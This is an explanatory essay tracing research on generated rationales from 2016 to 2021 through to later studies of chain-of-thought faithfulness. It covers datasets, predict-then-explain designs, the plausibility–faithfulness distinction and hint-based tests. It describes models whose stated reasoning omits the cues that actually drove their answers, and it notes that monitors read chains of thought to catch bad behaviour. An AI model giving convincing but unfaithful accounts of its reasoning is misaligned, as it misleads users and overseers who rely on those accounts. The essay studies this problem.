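# How Research on Generated Rationales, 2016 to 2021, Anticipated the Study of Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness

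## What are generated rationales and chains of thought?

A generated rationale is an explanation that a machine-learning model produces for its own prediction. A chain of thought is step-by-step text that a language model writes before its final answer. Between 2016 and 2021, researchers in natural language processing trained mostly small models to give reasons for their answers. Starting in 2022, much larger language models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Both kinds of text read like an account of how the model reached its answer, but they may not describe what the model actually did.

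*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's *plausibility*, which is how convincing it is to people, from its *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it represents the process that produced the prediction. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. For example, *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) cites a program that distinguished documents about Christianity from documents about atheism with 94% accuracy by relying on words in the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". If the program had also written "this message discusses scripture" each time it chose Christianity, readers would have found the explanation convincing even though it did not describe how the program made its prediction.

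### Two tasks, and the explanations people wrote for them

Two tasks recur throughout the early experiments. The first is natural language inference, in which a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must choose one of three labels: *entailment* if the premise implies the hypothesis, *contradiction* if it rules the hypothesis out, or *neutral* if it does neither. For example, the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed" are labelled *contradiction*. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) released SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 labelled pairs, all written by humans, in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*.

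The e-SNLI dataset adds explanations to those pairs. Camburu and colleagues hired crowd workers, showed them each pair with its correct label, and asked them why the label was correct. Workers first highlighted the words that mattered and then wrote a sentence using them. For the adult with the stick, the explanation is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." The researchers wanted sentences that would make sense on their own, so they preferred "Anyone can knit, not just women" to "It cannot be inferred they are women". They also had workers redo the 11% of explanations that only inserted the premise and hypothesis into a stock template. Even so, the researchers estimated an error rate of nearly 10% after grading a sample of 1,000 by hand. The rate was nearly 20% for entailment, partly because the hypothesis often repeats part of the premise and leaves little to explain.

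Commonsense question answering is the other task. In *CommonsenseQA*, Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) collected 12,247 multiple-choice questions that people find easy, without any accompanying text that contains the answers. They based the questions on ConceptNet, a large graph of everyday facts, such as that a gambler can lose money. A crowd worker saw one concept, such as "river", and three related ones ("waterfall", "bridge" and "valley"), then wrote a question that only one of the three would answer. Two more wrong options brought the total to five. People answered 89% of the questions correctly, and the best model at the time answered 56%.

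In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) then added human explanations to these questions, as e-SNLI had done for inference. They called the dataset CoS-E, short for Common Sense Explanations. One question is "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?" The options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion", and the human explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." This example comes from the first version of the question set, which had three options per question. A later version has five, and CoS-E covers both. CoS-E has 7,610 training questions in the first version and 9,741 in the second, far fewer than the about 549,000 training pairs in e-SNLI.

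CoS-E is also messier. Each question has an explanation from a single annotator, and the automatic checks could catch only the crudest failures. In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) found a question about a girl who thinks nobody should kiss boys. The right answer is "cooties", and the annotator's explanation is "american horror comedy film directed". A model that reproduced the CoS-E explanations perfectly would therefore reproduce some that make no sense.

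In both datasets, annotators who knew the right answer explained why it was right, with no model in front of them. This matters more for faithfulness than the noise does, because nothing they wrote describes how any model works. A network that learns to imitate their explanations learns what a person would say to support an answer. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore hold that training a text generator this way favours plausibility and does not guarantee faithfulness.

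### Words from the input, or new sentences

The annotators' highlights and sentences correspond to two forms of explanation. An *extractive rationale* consists of words picked out of the input. A *free-text rationale*, also called a natural language explanation, consists of sentences that the model writes itself. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, found 65 datasets of human explanations and sorted them into highlights, free text and structured explanations, which follow a set format.

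Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, gave the extractive approach an influential form. Their material was beer reviews, in which a drinker writes a paragraph and awards stars for look, smell and so on. If the model predicts five stars for look, it should also pick out the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". One component, the generator, selects words. Another, the encoder, predicts the rating from the selected words alone. The two train together to make this cost small:

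cost = ‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁‖z‖ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

Here x is the review, y the true ratings, and z a string of ones and zeros marking which words the generator keeps. The squared term is the error in the ratings that the encoder predicts from the kept words. The λ₁ term penalizes each word kept, which keeps the selection short. The λ₂ term penalizes each switch between keeping and dropping, which favors phrases over scattered words. Training uses no human rationales. For the beer's appearance, about 96% of the words the model selected were in sentences that annotators had marked as being about appearance. The figure was about 81% for a rival method that selected words using the model's attention weights, which show how strongly a network weighs each word.

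Extraction works only when the reason is in the text. Narang and colleagues give the sentence "the city government denied the protesters a permit because they feared violence". To work out who "they" are, a reader needs to know that governments sometimes fear violence from protesters, which the sentence does not say. Likewise, no selection of words from the hamburger question states that people eat with friends for enjoyment. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, conclude that both inference and commonsense questions call for free text, which can fill in the missing step. But free text is harder to check. An experimenter can test a highlighted phrase by deleting it from a review and seeing whether the prediction changes, which is impossible with a free-text rationale because it was never part of the input.

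### Which comes first, and how many models

A system that gives both an answer and reasons usually produces one before the other. A *predict-then-explain* system chooses an answer and then writes reasons for it, while an *explain-then-predict* system writes the reasons first. Camburu and colleagues built both. Their predict-then-explain model picks a label, and a text generator then starts from that label to write a sentence of explanation. Their explain-then-predict system uses two separately trained networks. The first reads the premise and hypothesis and writes an explanation, and the second predicts the label from the explanation alone.

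That works on e-SNLI because the explanations usually reveal their label. An exception is "A woman is a person", which explains why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park", but explains equally well why the same premise contradicts "There is no person in the park".

The number of models is a separate choice. Wiegreffe and colleagues distinguish a *pipeline*, in which one model writes or selects the rationale and another predicts the answer from it, from a *self-rationalizing model*, in which one model outputs both. Pipelines differ in what the second model receives. The label network in e-SNLI receives only the explanation, so any information it uses from the input must pass through the explanation. The answering model that Rajani and colleagues built for CoS-E also receives the original question, so it could answer from the question and ignore the explanation.

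Terms vary between papers. Rajani and colleagues call it "reasoning" when the explanation comes before the answer and "rationalization" when it comes after. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) kept those terms and applied each to two setups, one that feeds explanations into the answering model and one that trains a single model to explain and answer. In one of the four resulting combinations, neither step comes first, because the model writes its explanation without conditioning on its answer and answers without conditioning on its explanation.

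### From bird pictures to reasoning models

The line of work began with images. In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) trained a system to name the species of a bird in a photograph and say why, for instance that a western grebe has a "long white neck, pointy yellow beak, and a red eye". They trained it on ordinary descriptions of birds and rewarded sentences from which another network could guess the species, so "a large bird in the water" would receive little reward. They distinguished "introspection", which explains how the model determined its output, from "justification", which explains how the visible evidence fits the output, and chose justification because it would help non-experts more. Hase and colleagues later remarked that the system explains the image's label and not the classifier's output. This is slightly overstated, since the text generator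 does receive the species that the classifier predicted, but it describes the system's aim correctly.

A year later, in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017) assembled about 100,000 algebra problems with worked solutions, a dataset now known as AQuA. One problem asks for the chance that two cards from a pack are both kings. The solution counts 1,326 possible pairs, then 6 pairs of kings, and divides to get 1/221. Solutions averaged about 106 tokens (words, numbers or symbols), longer than the problems themselves. The model wrote a solution first, then chose among five options. Ling and colleagues argued that their rationales were more faithful than the after-the-fact descriptions in most earlier work, because the rationale gives rise to the answer. This argument rests on the order of the two steps, and it does not rule out a model that writes a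 solution and then picks its option on other grounds. The same problem arises with chains of thought.

e-SNLI followed in 2018 and CoS-E in 2019. By 2020 the specialised architectures had become unnecessary. Narang and colleagues took T5, a general text-to-text model from Google, and trained it further on human explanations. To get an explanation they put the word "explain" in front of the input, and the model would return something like "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". They conceded that their model might simply make up a reasonable-sounding explanation, a passage that Wiegreffe and colleagues quote as the starting point for their own tests.

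In January 2022, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang et al., 2022) introduced chain-of-thought prompting, which involved no training. The prompt contained a few worked examples, usually eight, followed by a new question. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each, and the solution includes the step 5 + 6 = 11. The new question is about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the examples gave only answers, the model answered 27. When they also included the reasoning, the model wrote its own steps and reached the correct answer, 9.

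On GSM8K, a benchmark of such word problems, the method raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 17.9% to 56.9%. It helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and often did worse than without them. Wei and colleagues also tested the method on two datasets from the rationale literature. PaLM's accuracy rose from 25.2% to 35.8% on AQuA and by less than two percentage points on CommonsenseQA. The examples soon became optional. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) recounts that the instruction "Let's think step by step" is enough to make a model write a chain.

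With reasoning models, developers began to train the chain of thought itself. These models learn mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, which learned in this way to use its chain of thought productively. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1 and a related experimental model, R1-Zero, which learned without any human-written reasoning. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), R1-Zero's rewards came from fixed rules that checked whether the final answer was correct and the output had the right format.

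The table below places each system by its order and by the number of models.

| Work | Path to the answer | Order | Models | Where the reasons come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendricks and colleagues, 2016 | image → species → sentence | predict-then-explain | classifier with a text generator attached | human descriptions of birds |
| Lei and colleagues, 2016 | review → selected words → rating | explain-then-predict | pipeline, both parts trained together | the input; no human rationales |
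| Ling and colleagues, 2017 | problem → solution → option | explain-then-predict | self-rationalizing | training on human solutions |
| Camburu and colleagues, 2018 | sentence pair → label → explanation | predict-then-explain | self-rationalizing | training on human explanations |
| Camburu and colleagues, 2018 | sentence pair → explanation → label | explain-then-predict | pipeline; label from the explanation alone | training on human explanations |
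| Rajani and colleagues, 2019 (main system) | question → explanation → answer | explain-then-predict | pipeline; question still available | training on human explanations |
| Narang and colleagues, 2020 | input → answer → explanation | predict-then-explain | self-rationalizing | training on human explanations |
| Wei and colleagues, 2022 | question → chain of thought → answer | explain-then-predict | self-rationalizing; question still available | a few examples in the prompt |
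| Reasoning models, from 2024 | question → long chain of thought → answer | explain-then-predict | self-rationalizing; question still available | mainly reinforcement learning |

Of the earlier entries in the table, only the 2017 algebra solver has the same pattern as chain-of-thought prompting, and Wei and colleagues credit that work as the pioneer. They distinguish their method from natural language explanations, which they say come with the answer or after it, but the table shows two exceptions, in e-SNLI and CoS-E, where the explanation comes before the answer. The methods do differ in purpose. Most research on explanations aimed to make models interpretable, whereas Wei and colleagues call interpretability "just a side effect" of chain-of-thought prompting.

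### What changed in between

The most visible difference is size. The standard T5 model in the rationale experiments has 220 million parameters, so PaLM is roughly 2,500 times as large. Training matters at least as much. Models trained on e-SNLI or CoS-E learned to match human explanations word by word, which pushes their text towards what people find convincing. R1-Zero's rewards depended on the answer and the format, and this affected its reasoning, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes as hard to read and prone to mixing languages. For R1, the developers added thousands of examples of conversational, human-like thinking, along with training for consistent language. A finished reasoning model has therefore been trained to produce reasoning that leads to right answers and reads well, but neither goal rewards an accurate description of the model's own computation.

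Chains of thought are also longer than earlier rationales. An e-SNLI explanation is typically a single sentence, and Rajani and colleagues capped their generated explanations at 20 tokens. A chain of thought has steps, each of which can depend on the one before. This allows experiments that make little sense on a single sentence, such as cutting the text off halfway or inserting an error in the third step to see whether the answer changes.

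## What did "faithful" mean before chain-of-thought prompting?

Interpreting such an experiment requires some idea of what makes an explanation faithful, and in 2020 researchers had not agreed on one. Jacovi and Goldberg surveyed the field in an opinion piece and found that most papers used their own test of faithfulness, based on their own unstated definition. Researchers also called faithfulness "fidelity", "transparency" and several other names, and many confused it with plausibility or never said which of the two they meant.

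Jacovi and Goldberg thought it was dangerous to mistake a convincing explanation for a faithful one. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge believes describes the model's reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may make a legal decision on grounds the model never used. They suggest that this may be the worst case, because an explanation that made no sense would at least put the judge on guard.

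Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, show that an explanation can be faithful without being convincing, and vice versa. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. Asking people which words they would rely on, then presenting their answers as the model's reasons, would produce a very convincing explanation that had nothing to do with the model. They also cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to put almost no attention on "he" and "she" while it still used gender to make its predictions, so anyone inspecting the attention weights would have thought the model was unbiased.

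### The assumptions behind the tests

The definition refers to a model's "reasoning process", but nobody had a formal account of what that is or how to compare it with an explanation, so researchers instead tested for properties they believed good explanations should have. Jacovi and Goldberg traced these tests to three assumptions, which they set out without endorsing.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If this holds, a researcher can discredit an explanation method by finding two models that always agree but receive different explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter did this for attention weights in 2019 by training models to mimic another model's predictions with different attention. Researchers can also use the assumption to test explanations that can make predictions themselves, such as a short list of rules. The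 rules are unfaithful wherever they disagree with the model. When the explanation is only text, people can test it by reading it and guessing what the model will do.

Lyu and colleagues reject this assumption with a counterexample that is hard to answer. Different sorting algorithms return the same sorted list but take different steps to produce it, so faithful descriptions of them ought to differ.

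Under the *prediction assumption*, a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation method therefore fails if it gives different explanations for two nearly identical inputs with the same output. In one test, researchers add the same constant to every input and check whether the explanation changes while the decision stays the same. Such tests are harder to run on language because a word, unlike a pixel, cannot change imperceptibly. Lyu and colleagues also doubt the principle, because a model could recognise one photograph of a cat by its body and a nearly identical one by its ears, in which case the explanation should change.

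Finally, the *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Heat maps, which colour the words of an input by their importance, depend on this assumption. So does the deletion test, which counts a heat map as wrong if the prediction stays the same without the words marked important. But words overlap in the information they give a model. In "This movie is great. I love it", deleting "great" may change the prediction very little because "love" is still there, even if the model used both.

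Tests built on these assumptions are much better at refuting explanations than at confirming them. Under the prediction assumption, one pair of inputs that violates it is enough to refute a method, while confirming the method could require checking the entire input space. A refutation also depends on the assumption being true. Neural networks, like sorting algorithms, can produce the same outputs in different ways, so finding different explanations for two models that make the same predictions is weaker evidence against the explanation method than it seems.

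### Five guidelines

Jacovi and Goldberg also proposed five rules for testing faithfulness. The most basic is to say which property a test measures, and the other four rule out shortcuts.

Faithfulness should not be evaluated by asking people to judge the quality of explanations, because their ratings measure plausibility. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it. They would need to know how the model reached its prediction, and if they knew that, they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can write correct explanations to compare a method's output against.

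This claim about supervision is a little too strong, because an experimenter can sometimes plant the cause of a prediction. Lyu and colleagues describe shuffling the labels on a set of reviews, so that nothing in the text predicts the label, and then changing every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in the rest. A model that does better than chance must be using the articles, and a faithful explanation has to point to them. They regard this as a sanity check, since a method that passes in such an artificial setting may still fail on ordinary text. In biased-context experiments on chains of thought, the experimenter similarly adds a cue, sees the answer change, and so knows at least one thing that a full explanation would mention.

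A test of faithfulness should not rely on gold labels, the correct answers that people have supplied for a dataset. A model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes do, and relying on gold labels tends to give higher scores to explanations of what the model should have done.

Jacovi and Goldberg warn against trusting claims that a system is inherently interpretable, meaning that it reveals its reasoning by design. They argue that these claims need the same tests as explanations added afterwards. Researchers had made such claims about attention weights until experiments in 2019 cast doubt on them. The warning applies especially to chains of thought, which look like a record of the model's reasoning.

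Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people do a task better when they see a model's explanations, this does not show that the explanations are faithful. They imagine a system that produces heat maps, highlighting random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they trust the model more when it is right, and their results improve. Yet every heat map is unfaithful, because the highlighted words and marks played no special part in the prediction.

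People need the same distinction when they read chains of thought to catch bad behaviour. A chain can give a monitor enough information to detect that behaviour without accurately describing the model's computation.

### The forecast, and grading instead of pass or fail

In 2020, faithfulness studies usually produced a counterexample, a case where an explanation method failed. Jacovi and Goldberg expected this to continue because an explanation only approximates the process it describes. It loses information, so there will always be some inputs for which it doesn't match the process. They called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and considered it unproductive to keep proving that none exists.

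They wanted researchers to ask when a method is faithful *enough* to be useful, and suggested two ways to do so. One is to measure how faithful a method is for particular models and tasks, since it might work for the sentiment of film reviews and fail for question answering. The other is to measure how faithful it is in different regions of the input space, down to a single input, so that a user could rely on one explanation without relying on all of them. They left it to others to work out how to take these measurements.

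In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) came close to the first of these. They quoted the 2020 definition, then altered a model's chains of thought on eight tasks to see whether its answers changed. The share of answers that depended on the chain ranged from under 10% on some tasks to over 60% on others, and it also varied with model size. They concluded that chains of thought can be faithful if the model and task are well chosen, which is the kind of answer Jacovi and Goldberg had asked for. They also admitted that, without independent knowledge of the model's reasoning, they could not say how much weight each test deserved. The scores therefore rank tasks but do not give a threshold above which a chain is safe to rely on.

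In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether concepts that a model uses both in its chain of thought and when answering directly drive its answer. The effect varied with depth in the network, a dimension the 2020 proposal did not mention, and peaked in the middle to late layers.

Much of the field still treated faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) observed that existing tests for large language models either disproved faithfulness by counterexample or measured post-hoc reasoning as a stand-in for unfaithfulness. *SIFT* (2026) defines true faithfulness as either 0 or 1 for each chain. This departs only partly from the graded view, because judging chains one at a time resembles the proposal to grade single inputs, and the detectors in *SIFT* score each chain between 0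 and 1 for how likely it is to be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg objected most to condemning a whole method because of a few failures.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, make nearly the same objection to biased-context experiments. A chain that leaves out a cue may be incomplete without being false, because any short text must omit most of a large network's computation. For some models, more than half of the chains that failed for not mentioning a cue passed a different faithfulness test. This is a good point, but if the missing factor decided the answer, the chain misleads the reader about what matters most, even if the rest of it is accurate.

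### The old distinction applied to large language models

Agarwal and colleagues restate the difference between plausibility and faithfulness for models that explain themselves. They argue that large language models tend towards plausibility because they learn first from trillions of tokens of human writing, and then from human feedback that rewards answers people find coherent.

In their version of the courtroom example, a model trained on old medical records predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and generates an explanation that lists the white blood cell count and serotonin level as the factors it used. A physician finds this reasonable and accepts the prediction, but the model relied on the number of days since the last visit or the weekday of the appointment.

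They also acknowledge that faithfulness is sometimes the wrong goal. A student who asks for the value of 5! needs to see 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120. If the model simply remembered the answer, saying so would be faithful but would teach the student nothing. How much faithfulness an explanation needs therefore depends on its use, which adds to the 2020 idea of a "sufficiently" faithful explanation.

One of their remedies, however, is in tension with the distinction. They suggest training models on curated datasets in which explanations follow correct reasoning patterns. The e-SNLI models learned to explain their predictions in much the same way, and the remedy has the same weakness. A model trained this way might reason better and still write out one line of reasoning while using another.

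### Do current tests follow the guidelines?

The definition has lasted, and *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) still begins its account of earlier work with the 2020 distinction. The guidelines have lasted less well, starting with the one against human judgement.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) built *FaithCoT-Bench*, a benchmark of more than 1,000 chains of thought, and had two experts label each chain faithful or unfaithful after reading it. They accept that nobody can observe the model's internal reasoning, but argue, citing Jacovi and Goldberg in support, that unfaithfulness often leaves visible traces in the text. The experts' final agreement was high, with Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) between 0.81 and 0.97, after they discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they could not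 settle. This agreement shows that two people can apply the same criteria consistently, but not that their labels are right about the model.

The criteria themselves are a problem. About 58% of the unfaithful chains received that label for "spurious reasoning", meaning that their steps did not really connect with the question or the answer. But a model may reason badly and report that reasoning accurately, in which case the chain is faithful by the 2020 definition. *C2-Faith* (2026) has the same problem because it counts a chain as unfaithful if a step is inconsistent with its context or the chain skips necessary reasoning. These criteria are useful for judging an argument, but they do not reveal how a model got its answer.

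In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) reanalysed the labels from FaithCoT-Bench and found that 69% of the chains labelled unfaithful had wrong answers. By their counts, the experts labelled 45% of chains with wrong answers unfaithful, compared with 14% of chains with right answers. Flagging every wrong answer identified the chains labelled unfaithful at least as well as any of the purpose-built metrics. It scored about 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and only a language model acting as judge did better, at 0.78.

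The labels cannot show whether models really are less faithful when they are wrong, or whether readers tend to call a bad argument unfaithful, an error Jacovi and Goldberg would expect from human judgement. Angdembay and colleagues take the labels as the standard, so when a metric that removes steps from the chain scored 0.35, worse than guessing, they counted this against the metric. The metric also failed on chains where a hint had changed the answer, which gives them some independent support because the experiment itself supplied those labels. They suggest the metric fails because a model that has truly solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing. This is the same weakness as in the linearity assumption, applied to reasoning steps instead of words.

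Lanham and colleagues kept closer to the guidelines. They did not have people rate the chains, and when they cut a chain short, they compared the new answer with the model's own earlier answer, whether or not that was correct. When they reworded chains or replaced them with dots, however, they measured accuracy, which requires gold labels. Accuracy suited their purpose of finding out why chains of thought improve performance, but it would not show when a model moved from one wrong answer to another.

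### When a language model is the judge

In biased-context experiments, the change in the answer shows, without relying on human judgement, that the cue had an effect, but somebody still has to decide whether the chain acknowledges the cue. With thousands of chains to read, researchers usually leave this to keyword searches or another language model.

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) tested how much this choice matters by classifying the same chains of thought in three ways. The chains came from 10,276 cases in which one of 12 models had switched to a wrong answer suggested by a hint. A search for set phrases classified 74.4% of them as faithful. When a panel of three language models reviewed the chains that the search had missed, the figure rose to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which was meant to decide whether the hint had served as a *reason* for the answer, classified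 69.7% as faithful.

The gap was widest when the hint was a professor's opinion. The search with the panel classified 97.3% of those chains as faithful, compared with 53.9% for Sonnet. In 883 cases only the search and panel classified the chain as faithful, and in 2 cases only Sonnet did. Agreement was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.06. The ranking of models also changed, with Qwen3.5-27B falling from first place to seventh. For DeepSeek-R1, the two methods gave faithfulness rates of 94.8% and 74.8%, while Chen and colleagues had reported 39% in 2025 using a different prompt, model version and judge.

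One typical disagreement shows how plausibility can again affect judgments of faithfulness. A model notes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry, and writes that it "also" arrives at B. The phrase search detects the mention of the professor and marks the chain faithful. Sonnet marks it unfaithful because, on Young's reading, it treats the analysis as evidence that the model reached B by itself and that the professor's suggestion was incidental. But the model had given a different answer before it saw the hint. Sonnet's verdict may be defensible, since the chain does not credit the professor, but its reasoning gets the facts of the experiment wrong. The convincing chemistry misled Sonnet about the model, much as a convincing explanation might mislead a person.

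Using a language model as judge need not break the guideline if the judge is asked only whether the text says that the hint influenced the answer. A reader can answer that without any theory of how the model works, whereas the text can't establish whether the hint was the real reason. Judges can still err on the easier question. The one Zaman and Srivastava used to detect mentions of a hint agreed with their own labels 80% of the time. The judges in *C2-Faith* also consistently overrated the completeness of chains with missing reasoning, so it would be unwise to assume that language models resist a fluent argument better than people do.

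Jacovi and Goldberg complained that "faithfulness" had many inconsistent definitions and asked for a formal one. Young mistakenly credits them with the view that it has several valid definitions, and concludes that the word covers a family of related things. His results are better read as evidence for their complaint. He recommends using at least two classifiers and reporting the range of results, which would show the uncertainty but not which figure, if any, describes the model.

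*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a companion study, uses terms more carefully. It uses "acknowledgment" for the presence of hint-related keywords and "faithfulness" for whether the chain reflects what drove the output, which it does not claim to measure. Sonnet had classed 46% of the professor cases as unfaithful, but in nearly the same set of cases, only 2.4% lacked hint-related keywords in both the reasoning and the final answer.

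## Do reasons given before the answer cause the answer?

A rationalization defends a conclusion already reached. When a model writes its reasons before its answer, it seems to have no conclusion to defend yet, so it is natural to assume that the reasons produce the answer. Rajani and colleagues built this assumption into their terms, calling explanations "reasoning" when they come before the answer and "rationalization" when they come after. Camburu and colleagues also called it "more natural" to think of the explanation first, and in 2018 they tried both orders on e-SNLI.

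### The two e-SNLI designs

Their predict-then-explain model started from InferSent, a classifier that converts the premise and hypothesis into numbers and picks a label from them. Adding a text generator to explain the label barely changed test accuracy, from 84.01% to 83.96%. The researchers graded the first 100 test examples by hand. The model had chosen the right label in 80 of them, and the explanations for those 80 scored 34.68% for correctness, with partial credit for explanations that gave only some of the necessary points.

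The two-network explain-then-predict system lowered accuracy to 81.71%, but 64.27% of its explanations were correct. Camburu and colleagues concluded that this design loses a little accuracy but gives more reason to trust that a correct label comes "for the right reasons".

A sample of 100 is large enough to show that the explain-then-predict system wrote better explanations. Each percentage is based on about 80 explanations, which gives a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way, and the gap is 30 points. But the systems differed in more than whether the explanation came first. The explain-then-predict system that scored 64.27% had an attention mechanism, which let it look back at individual words in the two sentences, and the predict-then-explain model had none. Without attention, the explain-then-predict system scored 49.8%, a 15-point lead that chance alone could almost account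 for in a sample this small. The researchers had also selected the predict-then-explain model for its label accuracy and the other system for how well it predicted human explanations.

Two later comparisons used stronger language models. In *NILE*, Kumar and Talukdar (2020) rebuilt the explain-then-predict system and compared it with one that first picked a label from the sentence pair and then explained that label. Five people graded each explanation. Explaining first no longer produced clearly better explanations, and it lowered accuracy by about five points.

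Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Are Training Resources Insufficient?*, used the same T5 model for both orders and found a smaller drop in accuracy from explaining first, which they attributed largely to training. Their answering model was trained on human explanations but tested on generated ones. When they trained it on generated explanations instead, its accuracy rose from 89.22% to 90.34%, close to the 90.81% of the model that answered first.

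| Work | Order | Label accuracy on e-SNLI | Correct explanations, among examples with the right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camburu and colleagues | answer first | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Camburu and colleagues | explanation first | 81.71% | 64.27% |
| Kumar and Talukdar | answer first | 91.49% | 90.44% |
| Kumar and Talukdar | explanation first | 86.22% | 92.47% |
| Jang and Lukasiewicz | answer first | 90.81% | not graded |
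| Jang and Lukasiewicz | explanation first | 89.22% | not graded |

The comparison in *NILE* also undermines the claim about "the right reasons". Its answer-first system chose labels without access to any explanation, so the explanations cannot have caused the labels. Graders still accepted about nine in ten of the explanations, so the grades measured plausibility rather than how the model chose its labels.

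Narang and colleagues obtained equally good ratings from a single model that always wrote its answer before its explanation. The largest version, with 11 billion parameters, labelled 92.3% of e-SNLI pairs correctly. In 90% of the cases checked, most raters accepted its explanation, compared with 78% for the dataset's own human explanations. Each word such a model writes depends only on the input and the words before it, so an explanation that follows the answer can't have influenced it.

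Narang and colleagues conceded that the model might be making its explanations up, much as people might. Their other results make this plausible. On CoS-E, the model wrote explanations of similar quality even when trained on only 100 human examples. It also explained its answers on MNLI, another inference dataset, where it had seen labels but no explanations, and raters accepted 82% of these explanations. The model had evidently learned a general way of explaining answers and could apply it to answers it had learned to give without explanations.

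### The hidden answer

Reasons given after an answer cannot have caused it, but reasons given before it may not have caused it either. Kumar and Talukdar argued that even the explain-then-predict system in e-SNLI resembles one that explains after the fact. The system's first network learns to write the explanation that a person gave for the correct label. People explain a contradiction differently from an entailment, so the network "must first infer that label" to write the right sort of explanation.

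The wording then reveals the label. One human explanation for a *neutral* pair is "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother." The phrase "does not imply" suggests *neutral* to anyone who has seen a few such explanations, whatever the sentences are about. The second network could predict the label from that phrase and ignore the argument. Although the explanation comes before the answer, the network that wrote it may already have determined the label.

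An experiment by Wiegreffe and colleagues indicates how much of the decision is made by the model that writes the explanation. They trained one T5 model to write explanations without showing it any labels, and another to identify the label from a human explanation alone. Given the first model's explanations, the second identified the correct e-SNLI label 89.11% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. The first model had therefore, in effect, already classified most of the pairs when it wrote the explanations. On the five-option version of CoS-E, the figure was only 45.45%, so the explanations there often failed to indicate the right answer.

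Wiegreffe and colleagues mainly wanted to show that a model writes more informative explanations when it also learns to give the answer. Their e-SNLI result only partly supports the objection, because it shows which network determines the answer but not when. A network that writes one word at a time might settle on *contradiction* before its first word, or it might first write "Holds a stick implies using hands" and settle on *contradiction* because of those words. In the second case the reasons would have contributed to the answer, so "must first infer" is too strong.

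Extractive rationales, such as those for beer reviews, can have the same problem. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a hypothetical model that reads the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Its selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, but also to highlight the kinds of words that people highlight. It classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" but passes on "disappointed", which leads the predictor to the same classification. Anyone inspecting the highlight would think the model had simply misread "disappointed", although replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would have changed the prediction.

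Jacovi and Goldberg describe this as a select-then-predict system that has become "predict-select-predict", with a hidden first step. They propose making that step explicit by having the model predict from the full text, select words, and then check that it would make the same prediction from those words alone. The selected words are then presented as evidence for a decision already made, not as its cause. This reflects the order of events more accurately, but the selected words are no longer meant to show everything that influenced the decision.

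An answer can follow an explanation without being based on it, and the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out the reverse problem in the work of Rajani and colleagues. Their generator produced nearly identical explanations whether or not it had been given the answer, which suggests that it may not have used the answer.

Lanham and colleagues make the same point about chains of thought. The model produces its reasoning before its answer, they write, "but this sequential relationship does not imply a causal one." They call reasoning post-hoc if the model produces it after the conclusion is guaranteed, and they tested for this by cutting chains of thought short and asking the model to answer early. Other researchers have since looked for the conclusion inside the model.

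### Reading the answer from inside the model

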